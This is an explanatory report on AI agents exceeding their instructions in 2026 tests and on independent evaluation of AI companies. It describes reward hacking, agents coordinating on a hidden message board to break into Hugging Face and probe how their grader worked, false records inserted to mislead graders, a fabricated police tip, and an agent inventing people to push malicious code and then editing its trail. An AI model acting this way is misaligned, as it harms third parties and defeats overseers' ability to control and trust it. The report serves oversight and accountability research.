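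Suppose the finance director from the invoice example replaces her program with an AI agent and tells it to clear every overdue bill by Friday. One bill is for €8,000, but she has capped payments at €5,000, so the bank rejects it. The model receives the rejection in the same form as an error about a mistyped account number, and both leave the task unfinished. The agent could report the problem to her, or it could send two payments of €4,000, which would complete the task but defeat the purpose of the cap.

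Training affects how a model carries out a task. Developers let the model attempt many tasks and reward the successful attempts, which makes it more likely to repeat the actions behind them. If the grading program counts a split payment as a success, the model learns to split payments. Researchers call this reward hacking, which means passing a check without doing the work it is meant to measure.

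OpenAI found examples of agents exceeding their instructions when it reviewed the training records of the model behind the break-in described below. In one task, an agent had to recreate a program without seeing the original. It found a way to access the original, copied it and received a reward. Such cheating became more common as training went on.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

Hugging Face runs a website where people share AI models and data. In July 2026 OpenAI was measuring how well its models could hack, using a set of 898 tasks called ExploitGym. In each task, an agent gets a program with a known flaw and must use that flaw to retrieve a hidden piece of data. Under the instructions, agents could use only that flaw, and any other route would count as a failure. OpenAI ran the agents in sandboxes, which are computing environments cut off from other systems and the internet.

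The most detailed outside account is *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. Two METR staff and a researcher from Redwood Research worked at OpenAI's offices for six days. They took no payment, though OpenAI gave them free use of its models. OpenAI set the dates they could examine and could remove confidential information from their report.

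Many of the tasks were accidentally impossible because the flaw did not allow an attack. Agents given these tasks looked for other ways to pass. Some discovered that they could leave notes for one another on an internal server that supplied them with software. About 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files there, and about 700 of them took part in the attack.

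OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents. If that means at least 20,000, at most 6% of them used the message board and at most 3.5% joined the attack. But of the 533 agents that METR counted as active on the board when the attack began, over 90% took part.

The agents got onto the internet through the same server, found login details that Hugging Face users had left exposed, and worked their way into the company's systems between 11 and 13 July. They took control of some of its servers and downloaded private code. Hugging Face said the agents had also opened five customer datasets, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). Early on 12 July, many of the agents stopped running for reasons METR could not establish, and Hugging Face locked out the rest the next day.

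### What the agents were trying to find out

Before the attack, agents on the board had worked out how to calculate the hidden data for any task. They did not use the method because they had read the research paper on ExploitGym and concluded that the grader would check how they had obtained each answer. They then looked for ways to fool the grader, and hundreds of them broke into Hugging Face to find clues about how the grader worked. OpenAI had never set up that check, so the agents could have passed with the answers they had.

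This account of their motives comes from the reasoning the agents wrote out before they acted. METR used an AI model to classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. It found that 97 showed an interest in the grader, 89 in finding solutions or records of earlier attempts, and 21 in helping other agents. Learning about the grader was the main motive for about 60 of the 100, but Hugging Face described the attack as an attempt to get the answers to the test. METR had much more evidence than Hugging Face, but it did not have time to check the classifications closely and thought the two motives were often hard to separate.

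The agents recognized that the attack was outside their task. One wrote, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra." METR found that this recognition very rarely changed their behavior. Some agents gave up their own chance of passing to run risky experiments that might help the others.

The investigation was difficult even with OpenAI's cooperation. Agents had inserted false entries in about 7% of the records while testing ways to mislead the grader. The entries METR found were small and obvious, but it may have missed subtler ones. There was also far too much text for the three investigators to read, so they relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model that had powered about 5% of the agents in the attack. The model made errors and often adopted the viewpoint of the agents it was reviewing. The counts of agents and messages are therefore more reliable than the account of why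 the agents acted as they did.

### The warnings OpenAI missed

OpenAI's technical report calls the break-in an "outlier scenario" that combined impossible tasks, agents that kept working for a very long time, and messages from other agents. According to the report, the 198 of 898 tasks (22%) that no model had ever solved made up 93% of the tasks discussed on the message board, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up there as a solved one.

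The company had several chances to intervene. Agents had been leaving notes for one another on the server since May. On 27 June a security alert led staff to a message board in an earlier ExploitGym run, and they decided the run could continue. On 5 July, after heavy traffic from the agents crashed the server, staff discovered that agents had taken control of it. They fixed the flaw they knew about and resumed testing on 7 July. The leaders responsible for handling incidents had not yet understood the importance of the message board, and agents created a new one on 8 July.

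OpenAI did not notice the attack on Hugging Face while it was happening. Hugging Face announced on 16 July that someone had broken in. On 19 July an alert about agents attacking OpenAI's own systems set off an investigation, and the next day OpenAI connected its agents to the break-in.

It had switched off the filters that its products use to block dangerous hacking, to measure the models' full ability. In later experiments, agents' tendency to attack systems outside the task could fall more than a hundredfold when they ran with the software and standing instructions that customers get. Even that may not be enough for a product with millions of users. If 2% of runs went out of bounds without these protections, a hundredfold fall would still leave 200 in every million.

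### Claude and the Philadelphia police

Anthropic disclosed a similar problem in July, when its review of more than 141,000 cybersecurity test runs found that its models had gained unauthorised access to real systems, according to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026). A misunderstanding with a testing partner had left the test environment connected to the internet. By September, Anthropic had scanned 481 million transcripts and found four such incidents, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*.

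That is about one incident per 120 million transcripts, but the rate is almost meaningless as a risk estimate because most of those transcripts probably gave the model no opportunity to attack a real system by mistake. The instructions had also told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access. A model that attacks a real website after being told it is fake is easier to excuse than the agents that recognised Hugging Face as off limits.

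In October Anthropic also reported unintended actions outside hacking tests. It had asked Claude Haiku 4.5, one of its smaller models, to invent and perform example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. One page was a Philadelphia police appeal for information about an unsolved murder. The model filled in the page's form, writing that it remembered seeing someone near the scene who matched the description, although the page contained no description.

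The instructions had forbidden the model to log in, open accounts, enter personal data, buy anything or submit anything destructive. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) noted that they did not forbid it to submit forms. The model therefore arguably broke no explicit rule, although any person given the same list would have known not to invent a witness. In the Delft philosophers' terms, it tracked the wording of the instructions but not the reasons for them.

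The police received the tip on 18 July, and it was treated as spam. Anthropic told them about it 81 days later, on 7 October, according to CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"*. The police criticised the company for taking two months to report the incident, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police* (2026).

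Anderson (2026) reported in *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* that, in a separate incident, a model submitted forms to another government website when it should have stopped before submitting them. Anthropic has cut off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it confirms that its monitoring reliably catches such behaviour. The false tip did little harm, but it went unnoticed for much longer than the break-in at Hugging Face, probably because one more useless message on a public form does not look like an attack.

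### The British institute's 122 test runs

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, gives the clearest count. AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs of a hacking exercise with seven models. In 10 of the runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. Two of these actions came from a single run of GPT-5.6 Sol and the other 17 from Anthropic's Mythos 5, which gives the following rates:

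| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 21% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 3% |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0% |
| All | 122 | 10 | 8% |

With so few runs, the true rate for Mythos 5 in this exercise could plausibly be anywhere from 11% to 35%. That range is too narrow because it was calculated as if the runs were independent, but later agents found and used public messages and accounts that an earlier agent had left.

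In the most serious case, an agent tried to add malicious code to a public software project. It invented several people and used them to pressure a volunteer maintainer into approving the change. When someone challenged the code in public, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless. The maintainer refused the change.

As the human in the loop, the maintainer did better than the officers who approved the strike on Minab or the recruiters in the hiring experiments. The maintainer could read the code, not just a summary, and had the power to refuse it. But AISI had not arranged this safeguard, and it admits that the margin between failure and success was narrow in several cases. Its staff noticed unusual traffic on 28 July, three days after the behaviour began, and stopped every run within about an hour.

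AISI had left internet access open and switched off the developers' safety filters, as was common in such tests. In some runs, a mistake also made the task appear impossible to complete within its limits. The mistake does not explain all of the misbehavior, because agents also misbehaved in runs where they had the instructions they needed to solve the task properly.

### How cheating spreads between agents

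The agents that found the message board were often already looking for ways to cheat, so the Hugging Face records cannot show whether agents joined the attack because others had. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) tested this kind of influence in 17 experiments with 20,111 agents running on six commercial models.

Each agent had to write a short program and check it against a set of tests. One test was wrong, so correct code failed it. The instructions forbade any attempt to get around the tests and required agents to report a task they could not complete. An agent cheated if it wrote code that produced the wrong answer the test expected, instead of honestly failing the test or reporting it.

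When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. Vaid then put agents in teams with a shared record of everyone's code, and 33% cheated in the first round, while the record was still empty. The cause was a single sentence telling the teams that their code would be accepted if it passed the tests they could see. When Vaid gave that sentence to agents working alone, 30 of 68 cheated. Without it, 4 of 68 team agents that saw an empty record cheated.

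After a teammate's cheat had appeared in the record as accepted, 94% of the agents that saw it cheated too. Rejecting the cheat reduced copying but did not stop it:

| What the agent saw in the record | Share that cheated |
|---|---|
| A cheat marked as accepted | 96% |
| The same cheat, with a note that an audit had reversed the acceptance | 68% |
| A cheat after review by another AI, which rejected nearly all of them | 34% |
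| Only honest work | 4% |

The rows come from several experiments, so only the first two rows are directly comparable. In the experiment with an AI reviewer, the reviewer approved 1 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that then saw a cheat in the record also cheated.

Vaid offers two explanations. The first is that agents treat an "accepted" label as permission, which is why removing it helps. The second is that the record contains code that passes the faulty test, so agents learn the method even from a rejected cheat. A company could therefore catch nearly every cheat and still spread cheating by leaving the rejected work where other agents can read it. Vaid suggests testing whether deleting the rejected work would help.

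Warnings worked best early, before the cheat was recorded as accepted. After an honest teammate posted a warning in the team's chat, 20% of agents cheated when the record did not label the cheat, compared with 82% when it was already recorded as accepted.

Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents each, in which every agent saw the work of six neighbours and one planted agent always cheated. On the first problem, the share of agents that cheated rose from 11% to 30% over three more rounds. Agents with a cheating neighbour cheated 44% of the time, compared with 2% for the rest. None of the 3,055 agents cheated on the second problem. In another experiment, however, 70% of agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated again on a new problem in the same conversation, compared with 32% of those that had started with an empty record.

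One OpenAI model supplied about 80% of the agents, so the percentages may not apply to other models. Claude Opus 5.5 never copied the accepted cheat and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases. In an earlier study by another group, a different Claude model copied cheats far more often than an OpenAI model, so the ranking may depend on the task. Every task was a programming problem with a broken test, and Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments. The results are good evidence that agents can pick up cheating from one another, but they do not show how often cheating starts in a real office.

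### Did the companies lose control?

OpenAI's term "outlier scenario" implies that the break-in was due more to the test than to the agents. Much of the evidence supports this. The companies and AISI had removed safeguards on purpose, some tasks were impossible, and some of OpenAI's agents had far larger budgets than its customers can buy. Most of the motives METR found also concerned the test. The agents were trying to get a passing grade, and there is little sign that they shared a larger plan.

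These conditions explain why nothing stopped the agents, but they only partly explain why the agents exceeded their instructions. A switched-off filter alone does not explain why an agent invented a group of people and used them to deceive a volunteer. OpenAI's training records show that models had been learning to exploit their surroundings before the test began. Newer models have not clearly improved. In September, AISI reported that in simulations OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra was more likely than the company's earlier models to tamper, without permission, with software that others rely on.

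Chin and colleagues define control by whether people achieve their goals, so a company can lose control even if the machine has no goals of its own. OpenAI's goal was to keep its agents inside their sandboxes. It failed to do so from 8 July until it began shutting down the tests on about 20 July, which means it lost control for about twelve days. The June alert shows that its sensing partly worked, and the failure was in the decision to let the run continue. The test conditions and weak containment explain how OpenAI lost control and are not evidence that it kept control.

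The incidents are much weaker evidence about ordinary use. AISI says it cannot tell how likely such behaviour is outside its test, or when the agents understood that their actions were real. Tests with hard tasks and no filters probably produce a higher rate of such behaviour than ordinary use does. But customers run many more agents than testers do and give them access to real accounts and money.

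If a company checked 10,000 ordinary runs and found no unsanctioned actions, its agents could still be taking them. Even at a true rate of 3 in 10,000, the check would have about a 5% chance of finding none, because 0.9997^10,000 is roughly 0.05. At a million runs a day, that rate would mean 300 incidents daily. The false tip in Philadelphia, which Anthropic took months to report, is the closest of these cases to ordinary use, because a small model was doing everyday tasks on public websites.

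### California's lawsuit against OpenAI

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued the OpenAI Foundation and its company, OpenAI Group PBC, on 16 November 2026. The *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* dismisses talk of "rogue" AI and calls the attack "entirely foreseeable", alleging that OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous, using a flawed environment and without proper oversight. The complaint directly challenges the idea of a responsibility gap by attributing the fault to human decisions made before the agents acted.

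The state claims that OpenAI broke unfair competition law, partly by misleading the public about its safety practices, and that its conduct is a public nuisance, a legal term for interference with rights that a whole community shares. According to Xinhua, the complaint alleges that OpenAI admitted to investigators that it had lost control of agents in more than 80 incidents during testing, but had publicly disclosed only 27. *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (Smalley, 2026) reports that the complaint also alleges the company answered subpoenas mostly with material that was already public.

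OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out for a problem every major AI company has identified (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). It pointed to the technical and independent reports published since the attack. That openness deserves credit, but the company's own report also helps the state's case because it documents warnings in May, June and early July. Those warnings made it foreseeable that agents would leave their sandboxes again. It is less clear whether anyone could have predicted an attack on this scale.

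The state is asking for up to $2,500 from each defendant for each violation, so the total depends on how the court counts violations. If each of the 700 attacking agents counted as one violation, the two defendants could together owe up to $3.5 million. If the court counted 80 incidents instead, the maximum would be $400,000. Either sum would be minor for a company of OpenAI's size. The state's other requests matter more. It wants the court to order changes to OpenAI's practices and to make the company give up any profits from the conduct.

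### Developer, deployer and user

In the Hugging Face case, OpenAI built the models, ran the agents and wrote the instructions, so it cannot blame a customer. In the other tests, these roles were divided between organisations. AISI chose to leave internet access open in its exercise, while Anthropic and OpenAI supplied the models and let AISI switch off their filters. In Anthropic's July incidents, an outside partner built the tests.

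Ordinary use can divide the roles among more parties. Suppose a software firm builds an accounting agent on a large AI company's model and sells it to another company's finance director. She tells the agent to settle a dispute with a supplier, and it breaks into the supplier's computers to find a missing delivery record. The AI company may say the software firm weakened the model's safeguards. The firm may say it relied on the model and the director wrote the instruction. The director may say she only asked the agent to settle the dispute and did not know it could break into computers.

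Criminal law is a poor fit because nobody in this chain intended a break-in. Civil law could still hold several parties liable if each had failed to take reasonable care. The August 2026 ruling on Amazon and Perplexity treated the customer, not the agent's maker, as the one accessing Amazon's computers. If courts extended that reasoning to agents that misbehave, blame could shift towards the user, who often knows the least about what the agent can do.

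A fairer division of liability would follow what each party could control. The AI company can test the model and decide who may remove its filters. The software firm chooses the tools and the monitoring, and the user chooses the task and the accounts the agent may use. The supplier should not have to work out which of them failed before she gets any money. One solution is to require the firm that runs the agent to compensate her first, whether or not it was at fault, and let it recover a share from the others. Rahwan and colleagues invoke a similar rule for dog bites, under which the owner is responsible.

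People affected by an AI agent's actions may not know who ran it, or even that an agent was involved. Hugging Face could see that it was being attacked, but only OpenAI's investigation established that the attackers were OpenAI's own agents. The Philadelphia police had a tip that looked ordinary until Anthropic contacted them. Any rule on compensation would therefore need to require records that link an agent's actions to the company running it, and notice to the people affected. A notification deadline that starts only when the company discovers the incident would be too weak, because a company could avoid it by not looking for incidents.

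## Independent evaluators inside AI companies

In September 2026, two months after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI each promised to let independent evaluators work inside their companies with "employee-like access". Independent evaluators are outside organisations that test a company's models or investigate how they behave. METR began such work at Anthropic in the autumn. OpenAI signed agreements with four groups in November, but on narrower terms than its chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised.

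### What tests from outside miss

For years, outside groups have tested models before release. OpenAI has supported such tests since GPT-4, and for GPT-5 they covered hacking, deception and long unsupervised tasks. Testers usually received a nearly finished model shortly before the public did.

Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing a model just before release is too late. Apollo, which studies whether AI models deceive their developers, notes that the Hugging Face break-in happened much earlier in development. Companies often use a model internally long before they release it. Many risks also depend on the company's own procedures, such as whether its monitoring covers every agent and how staff respond to an alarm. Nobody can learn about these procedures by testing a copy of the model, and METR could reconstruct the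 break-in only because OpenAI opened its records.

A model may behave better when it recognises a test. Suppose it recognises 90% of tests and cheats on only 0.1% of those, but cheats on 5% of ordinary tasks and of tests it doesn't recognise. The measured rate would be 0.9 × 0.1% + 0.1 × 5%, or about 0.6%, roughly an eighth of the rate on ordinary tasks. Evaluators inside the company can compare their test results with records of the model's ordinary work.

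Test results also go out of date. An agent's behaviour depends on its model, tools, instructions and filters, and the company can change any of these. If a tester finds in April that an invoice agent never splits payments to get around a limit, that result may no longer hold after the company installs a new model in May. The tester might not know about the change.

### METR's access to Anthropic

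Companies had shared confidential information with METR before. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, each participating company gave METR access to its most capable internal models and the reasoning those models wrote out. The companies then decided which non-public information METR could publish.

On 15 October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced a closer arrangement with METR, an independent evaluator. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* reports that six METR staff received company computers and workspace. They can use internal tools and systems almost as freely as Anthropic's own risk-assessment team, according to 春夏冬 (2026) in *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限*. Anthropic can require them to remove some sensitive information from their reports but cannot veto the reports, as Boero (2026) also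 reported in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*.

The loss of the company's veto is a real change. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* for METR under the earlier terms. They saw only Anthropic's internal risk report, and the company could have blocked their review, though the review appeared without redactions.

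In a larger project, METR examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. This matters because models that help build their successors could improve faster than people can check them. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff spent eleven weeks at the company and held about fifteen interviews, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though 1.3 or 3 times as fast would not have surprised them. They guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration.

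Access also let METR disagree with Anthropic on an important point. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR accepted that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought those models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research. Someone who had read only the public risk report would have had little basis for challenging the company on this.

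The public cannot check most of METR's reasoning. According to its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it was removing information that could help other AI developers move faster. METR was free to say that evidence had been redacted, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

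A committee of the British House of Commons then asked Anthropic about the redactions, but the company refused to give the committee the unredacted report. White (2026), who heads Anthropic's British and Irish business, accepted in a letter of 4 December that the redactions make METR's work hard for others to verify. Protecting secrets from competitors is a good reason not to publish them, but a weaker reason to withhold them from a parliamentary committee that could read them in private.

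### OpenAI's four agreements

OpenAI gave each evaluator a particular subject. According to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), six of its staff will spend four months investigating whether models try to undermine the controls on themselves or their successors. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of the company's own alignment tests, which look for problems such as deception and reward hacking. The main terms differ from METR's at Anthropic:

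| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duration | Ongoing | Four months | Six weeks |
| Subject | Risks from Anthropic's models and research | Whether models secretly work against their developers | Whether OpenAI's tests catch bad behaviour |
| Access | Most tools available to Anthropic's risk team | Selected models, training data and monitoring records | A handful of models and selected tests and records |
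| Company's power over the report | May require redactions, but has no veto | May request redactions of confidential information | May request redactions, and results on unreleased models stay private |

METR will also work at OpenAI, looking for misbehaviour in the company's largest run so far of reinforcement learning, which is training that rewards successful attempts. According to OpenAI's description, quoted in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026), METR can set its own priorities within that run. Goodfire will study the internal workings of models, mainly to help OpenAI's researchers fix problems during training. Mowshowitz thinks this looks like contract work. It could make the models safer, but it is a weaker check on the company because its main audience is OpenAI's own staff.

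Transluce's limit on unreleased models is the most worrying term, because outsiders know least about those models. Transluce will give its full findings to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which sits above the company's managers, but the public will not see them.

Apollo can publish what OpenAI staff tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it some other way. If an engineer says that a monitoring system was switched off for a weekend, for example, Apollo might establish this from a gap in the logs. If OpenAI declines to confirm a statement, Apollo can report the refusal and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions. OpenAI may not demand a redaction just because a finding is unfavourable. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* also provides for disclosure periods, during which the company can ask evaluators to delay publication.

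Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, criticised the arrangements in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). She said that only two of the four groups seemed to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none could read OpenAI's internal messages. Apollo must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with any employee OpenAI has not already approved. OpenAI replied that evaluators can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen its relationships with the evaluators over time.

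The evaluators have spoken openly about these limits. Transluce says its access is not comparable to an employee's. Apollo's head of research, Alex Meinke, complained that OpenAI treated the assignment as covering "one part of one model's training", according to EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot*. If Apollo finds nothing wrong there, the result will provide little evidence about the rest of the training or other models.

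Limited access can still produce useful findings. METR's *Updates* report that a METR employee and a colleague from Redwood Research spent three weeks trying to get past OpenAI's system for monitoring its own agents and found several new weaknesses. Companies also have reason to be careful about what they share with evaluators. METR had two security incidents in 2026, including the theft of a key to public models, though it believes no sensitive information leaked.

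### Who pays and who can end the access

METR took no payment for its autumn work at Anthropic, and Transluce is taking none from OpenAI. Both accept free computing, which is hard to avoid because the companies own the models. METR has its own funding and raised about $71 million in commitments over six months.

Anthropic pays Accenture, a consulting firm that will evaluate its models. According to *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026), Accenture was already the largest user of Anthropic's programming agent. Anthropic admits pooled or government funding would be better, but says neither exists yet. New York employers likewise choose and pay the auditors of their hiring software, and some have declined to publish the results.

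Apollo's and Transluce's pilots have time limits, so OpenAI can end them simply by not agreeing to continue. OpenAI also decides whether Transluce gets any extra access it requests. Transluce will publish which requests OpenAI granted and which it refused, so OpenAI at least risks public criticism if it refuses. OpenAI and Transluce intend to arrange a broader assessment in early 2027 but have not settled the details.

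METR's position at Anthropic may be no safer. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) argues that it is not, because METR has too few staff and Anthropic could revoke any authority it has. He adds that some METR staff have close social ties to people at AI companies, which METR acknowledges. METR's disagreement over the warning threshold is evidence that it does not simply approve what Anthropic does. But it does not answer the objection about authority, because METR could publish its disagreement but could not make Anthropic act on it.

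### The comparison with bank examiners

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors who work inside some banks. In their daily work, both groups sit among employees, read internal documents and ask questions, but they differ in what happens when the company refuses a request.

American bank examiners have the legal power to inspect a national bank's affairs and question its officers under oath, and their agencies can fine the bank, order it to stop a practice or remove its managers. Banks pay fees for this supervision but cannot dismiss the examiners because they dislike the findings. By contrast, if an AI company refuses a request from an evaluator working under contract, the evaluator can complain, appeal to a board committee or describe the refusal in public.

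Regulators do not always use their legal powers. When Silicon Valley Bank failed in March 2023, it had 31 unresolved warnings from its supervisors, about three times the average for similar banks. The Federal Reserve concluded in its own review that supervisors had not acted forcefully enough. Evaluators have one advantage over bank examiners, because examiners' reports and ratings are confidential, while METR can tell the public that it disagrees with Anthropic.

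Bank examiners also have rules to check against, such as the minimum capital a bank must hold for a given amount of risky lending. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that talk of auditing AI companies is premature because there are no settled methods for measuring whether a model might undermine human control. *Clarifying METR's auditing role*, an older post, explains that METR had not meant to claim it had audited anyone.

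Cotra's argument implies that redactions do more harm. While experts still disagree about the methods, outsiders need the evidence to find mistakes and work out better standards. If the methods were settled, readers could trust an examiner's verdict without seeing the evidence, much as they trust a bank's audited accounts.

### What public documents reveal about AI agents

Most researchers don't have this kind of access and have to rely on what companies publish. *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, which Leon Staufer and colleagues published in February 2026, measures how much companies disclose about 30 prominent agents. The team looked for 45 kinds of information about each agent, such as which model it runs on, what it can do without approval and how its developer tested it. They used public documents and asked the developers for corrections.

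The 2025 AI Agent Index found no published results from the developer's own safety tests for 25 of its 30 agents, and no information about outside testing for 23. Even among the 13 most autonomous agents, only four had published safety tests of the agent itself. Tests of the underlying model are a poor substitute because a model that only answers questions cannot make the mistakes an agent can, such as sending money to the wrong account.

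The index measures disclosure, so an agent with no published results may have passed many private tests or none. It also describes the market at the end of 2025, before many of today's agents existed. A customer can use it to see which questions a developer has left unanswered. The finance director choosing an invoice agent could ask for those answers before she signs a contract.

### Protecting people who test without an invitation

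Anyone with an account can test a released model, but doing so can be risky. If a researcher asks a chatbot for a poison recipe to see whether it refuses, the company's filters cannot easily distinguish her request from a poisoner's. The company may suspend her account or threaten to sue her for breaking its terms. American anti-hacking law is less of a threat to researchers than it used to be, but it does not stop a company from doing either.

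In *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024), Shayne Longpre and colleagues asked AI companies to promise two protections to people who test models in good faith and follow company rules for disclosing problems. Under a legal safe harbour, a company would not sue these researchers, and a technical safe harbour would protect their accounts. A university or another trusted body could vet researchers in advance, and anyone whose account the company suspends could appeal.

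A second paper, *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (2025) by Longpre and colleagues, proposes a standard form for reporting flaws, company programmes that accept reports of every kind of flaw, and a shared system for distributing the reports. A trick that defeats one company's safeguards often works on others, so a researcher who reports it to only one company leaves the rest exposed.

Parts of this have since become practice. The EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, commits companies that sign it not to retaliate against outside evaluators who meet certain conditions, such as not misusing private data or deliberately disrupting the service. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code, but Meta refused. In January 2026 HackerOne, which runs programmes that pay people for finding security flaws, published a standard promise that companies can adopt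 for AI research. American lawmakers have done less. In 2024 the US Copyright Office declined to create an exemption for AI safety research, partly because it thought the main obstacles lay outside copyright law.

Criminals could try to abuse these protections by calling themselves researchers. The legal promise is fairly easy to defend because it applies only to people who acted in good faith and reported what they found. Someone who sells a working attack gets no protection, and a company can still go to court if it doubts a person's story. Protecting accounts is riskier. If a company leaves an account open while a supposed tester collects instructions for making a dangerous virus, she will still have them after a ruling that she acted in bad faith. Vetting testers in advance reduces this danger, and companies could reserve the most dangerous tests for supervised laboratories. Neither should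 be required for a test such as checking whether a chatbot gives women worse career advice.

### Graded audits and public evaluators

Evaluations can involve very different amounts of work. Jurkovic and colleagues read one internal report, while METR's larger project at Anthropic took eleven weeks and drew on interviews and internal data. In *Frontier AI Auditing* (January 2026), Miles Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels to distinguish such evaluations. At the lowest level, auditors examine particular systems for a limited time, much as outside testers already do. At the highest, they check the company continuously, using methods that should work even if the company tries to deceive them, and governments could rely on the results to enforce a treaty.

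The scale would let a customer or regulator compare audits without reading every contract, and would make it harder for a company to present a short, narrow review as proof that it is safe. It would not resolve Cotra's objection, because an auditor with complete access may still not know how to measure a model's intentions. A level also does not by itself oblige a company to give auditors access.

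In November 2026 the European Commission's scientific advisers called for independent capacity to evaluate models. The EU's AI Act already lets the Commission demand access to a general-purpose model, appoint independent experts to evaluate it and fine a company that refuses. METR and Apollo lack these legal powers, but the powers are of little use without the skilled staff and computers to run tests, which the proposed capacity would provide. Public funding would also mean the evaluators did not depend on the company for their budget or their next invitation.

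Public evaluators can make the same mistakes as companies, as Britain's AI Security Institute did when it left internet access open in its hacking exercise. A European evaluator would also need someone to inspect its work.
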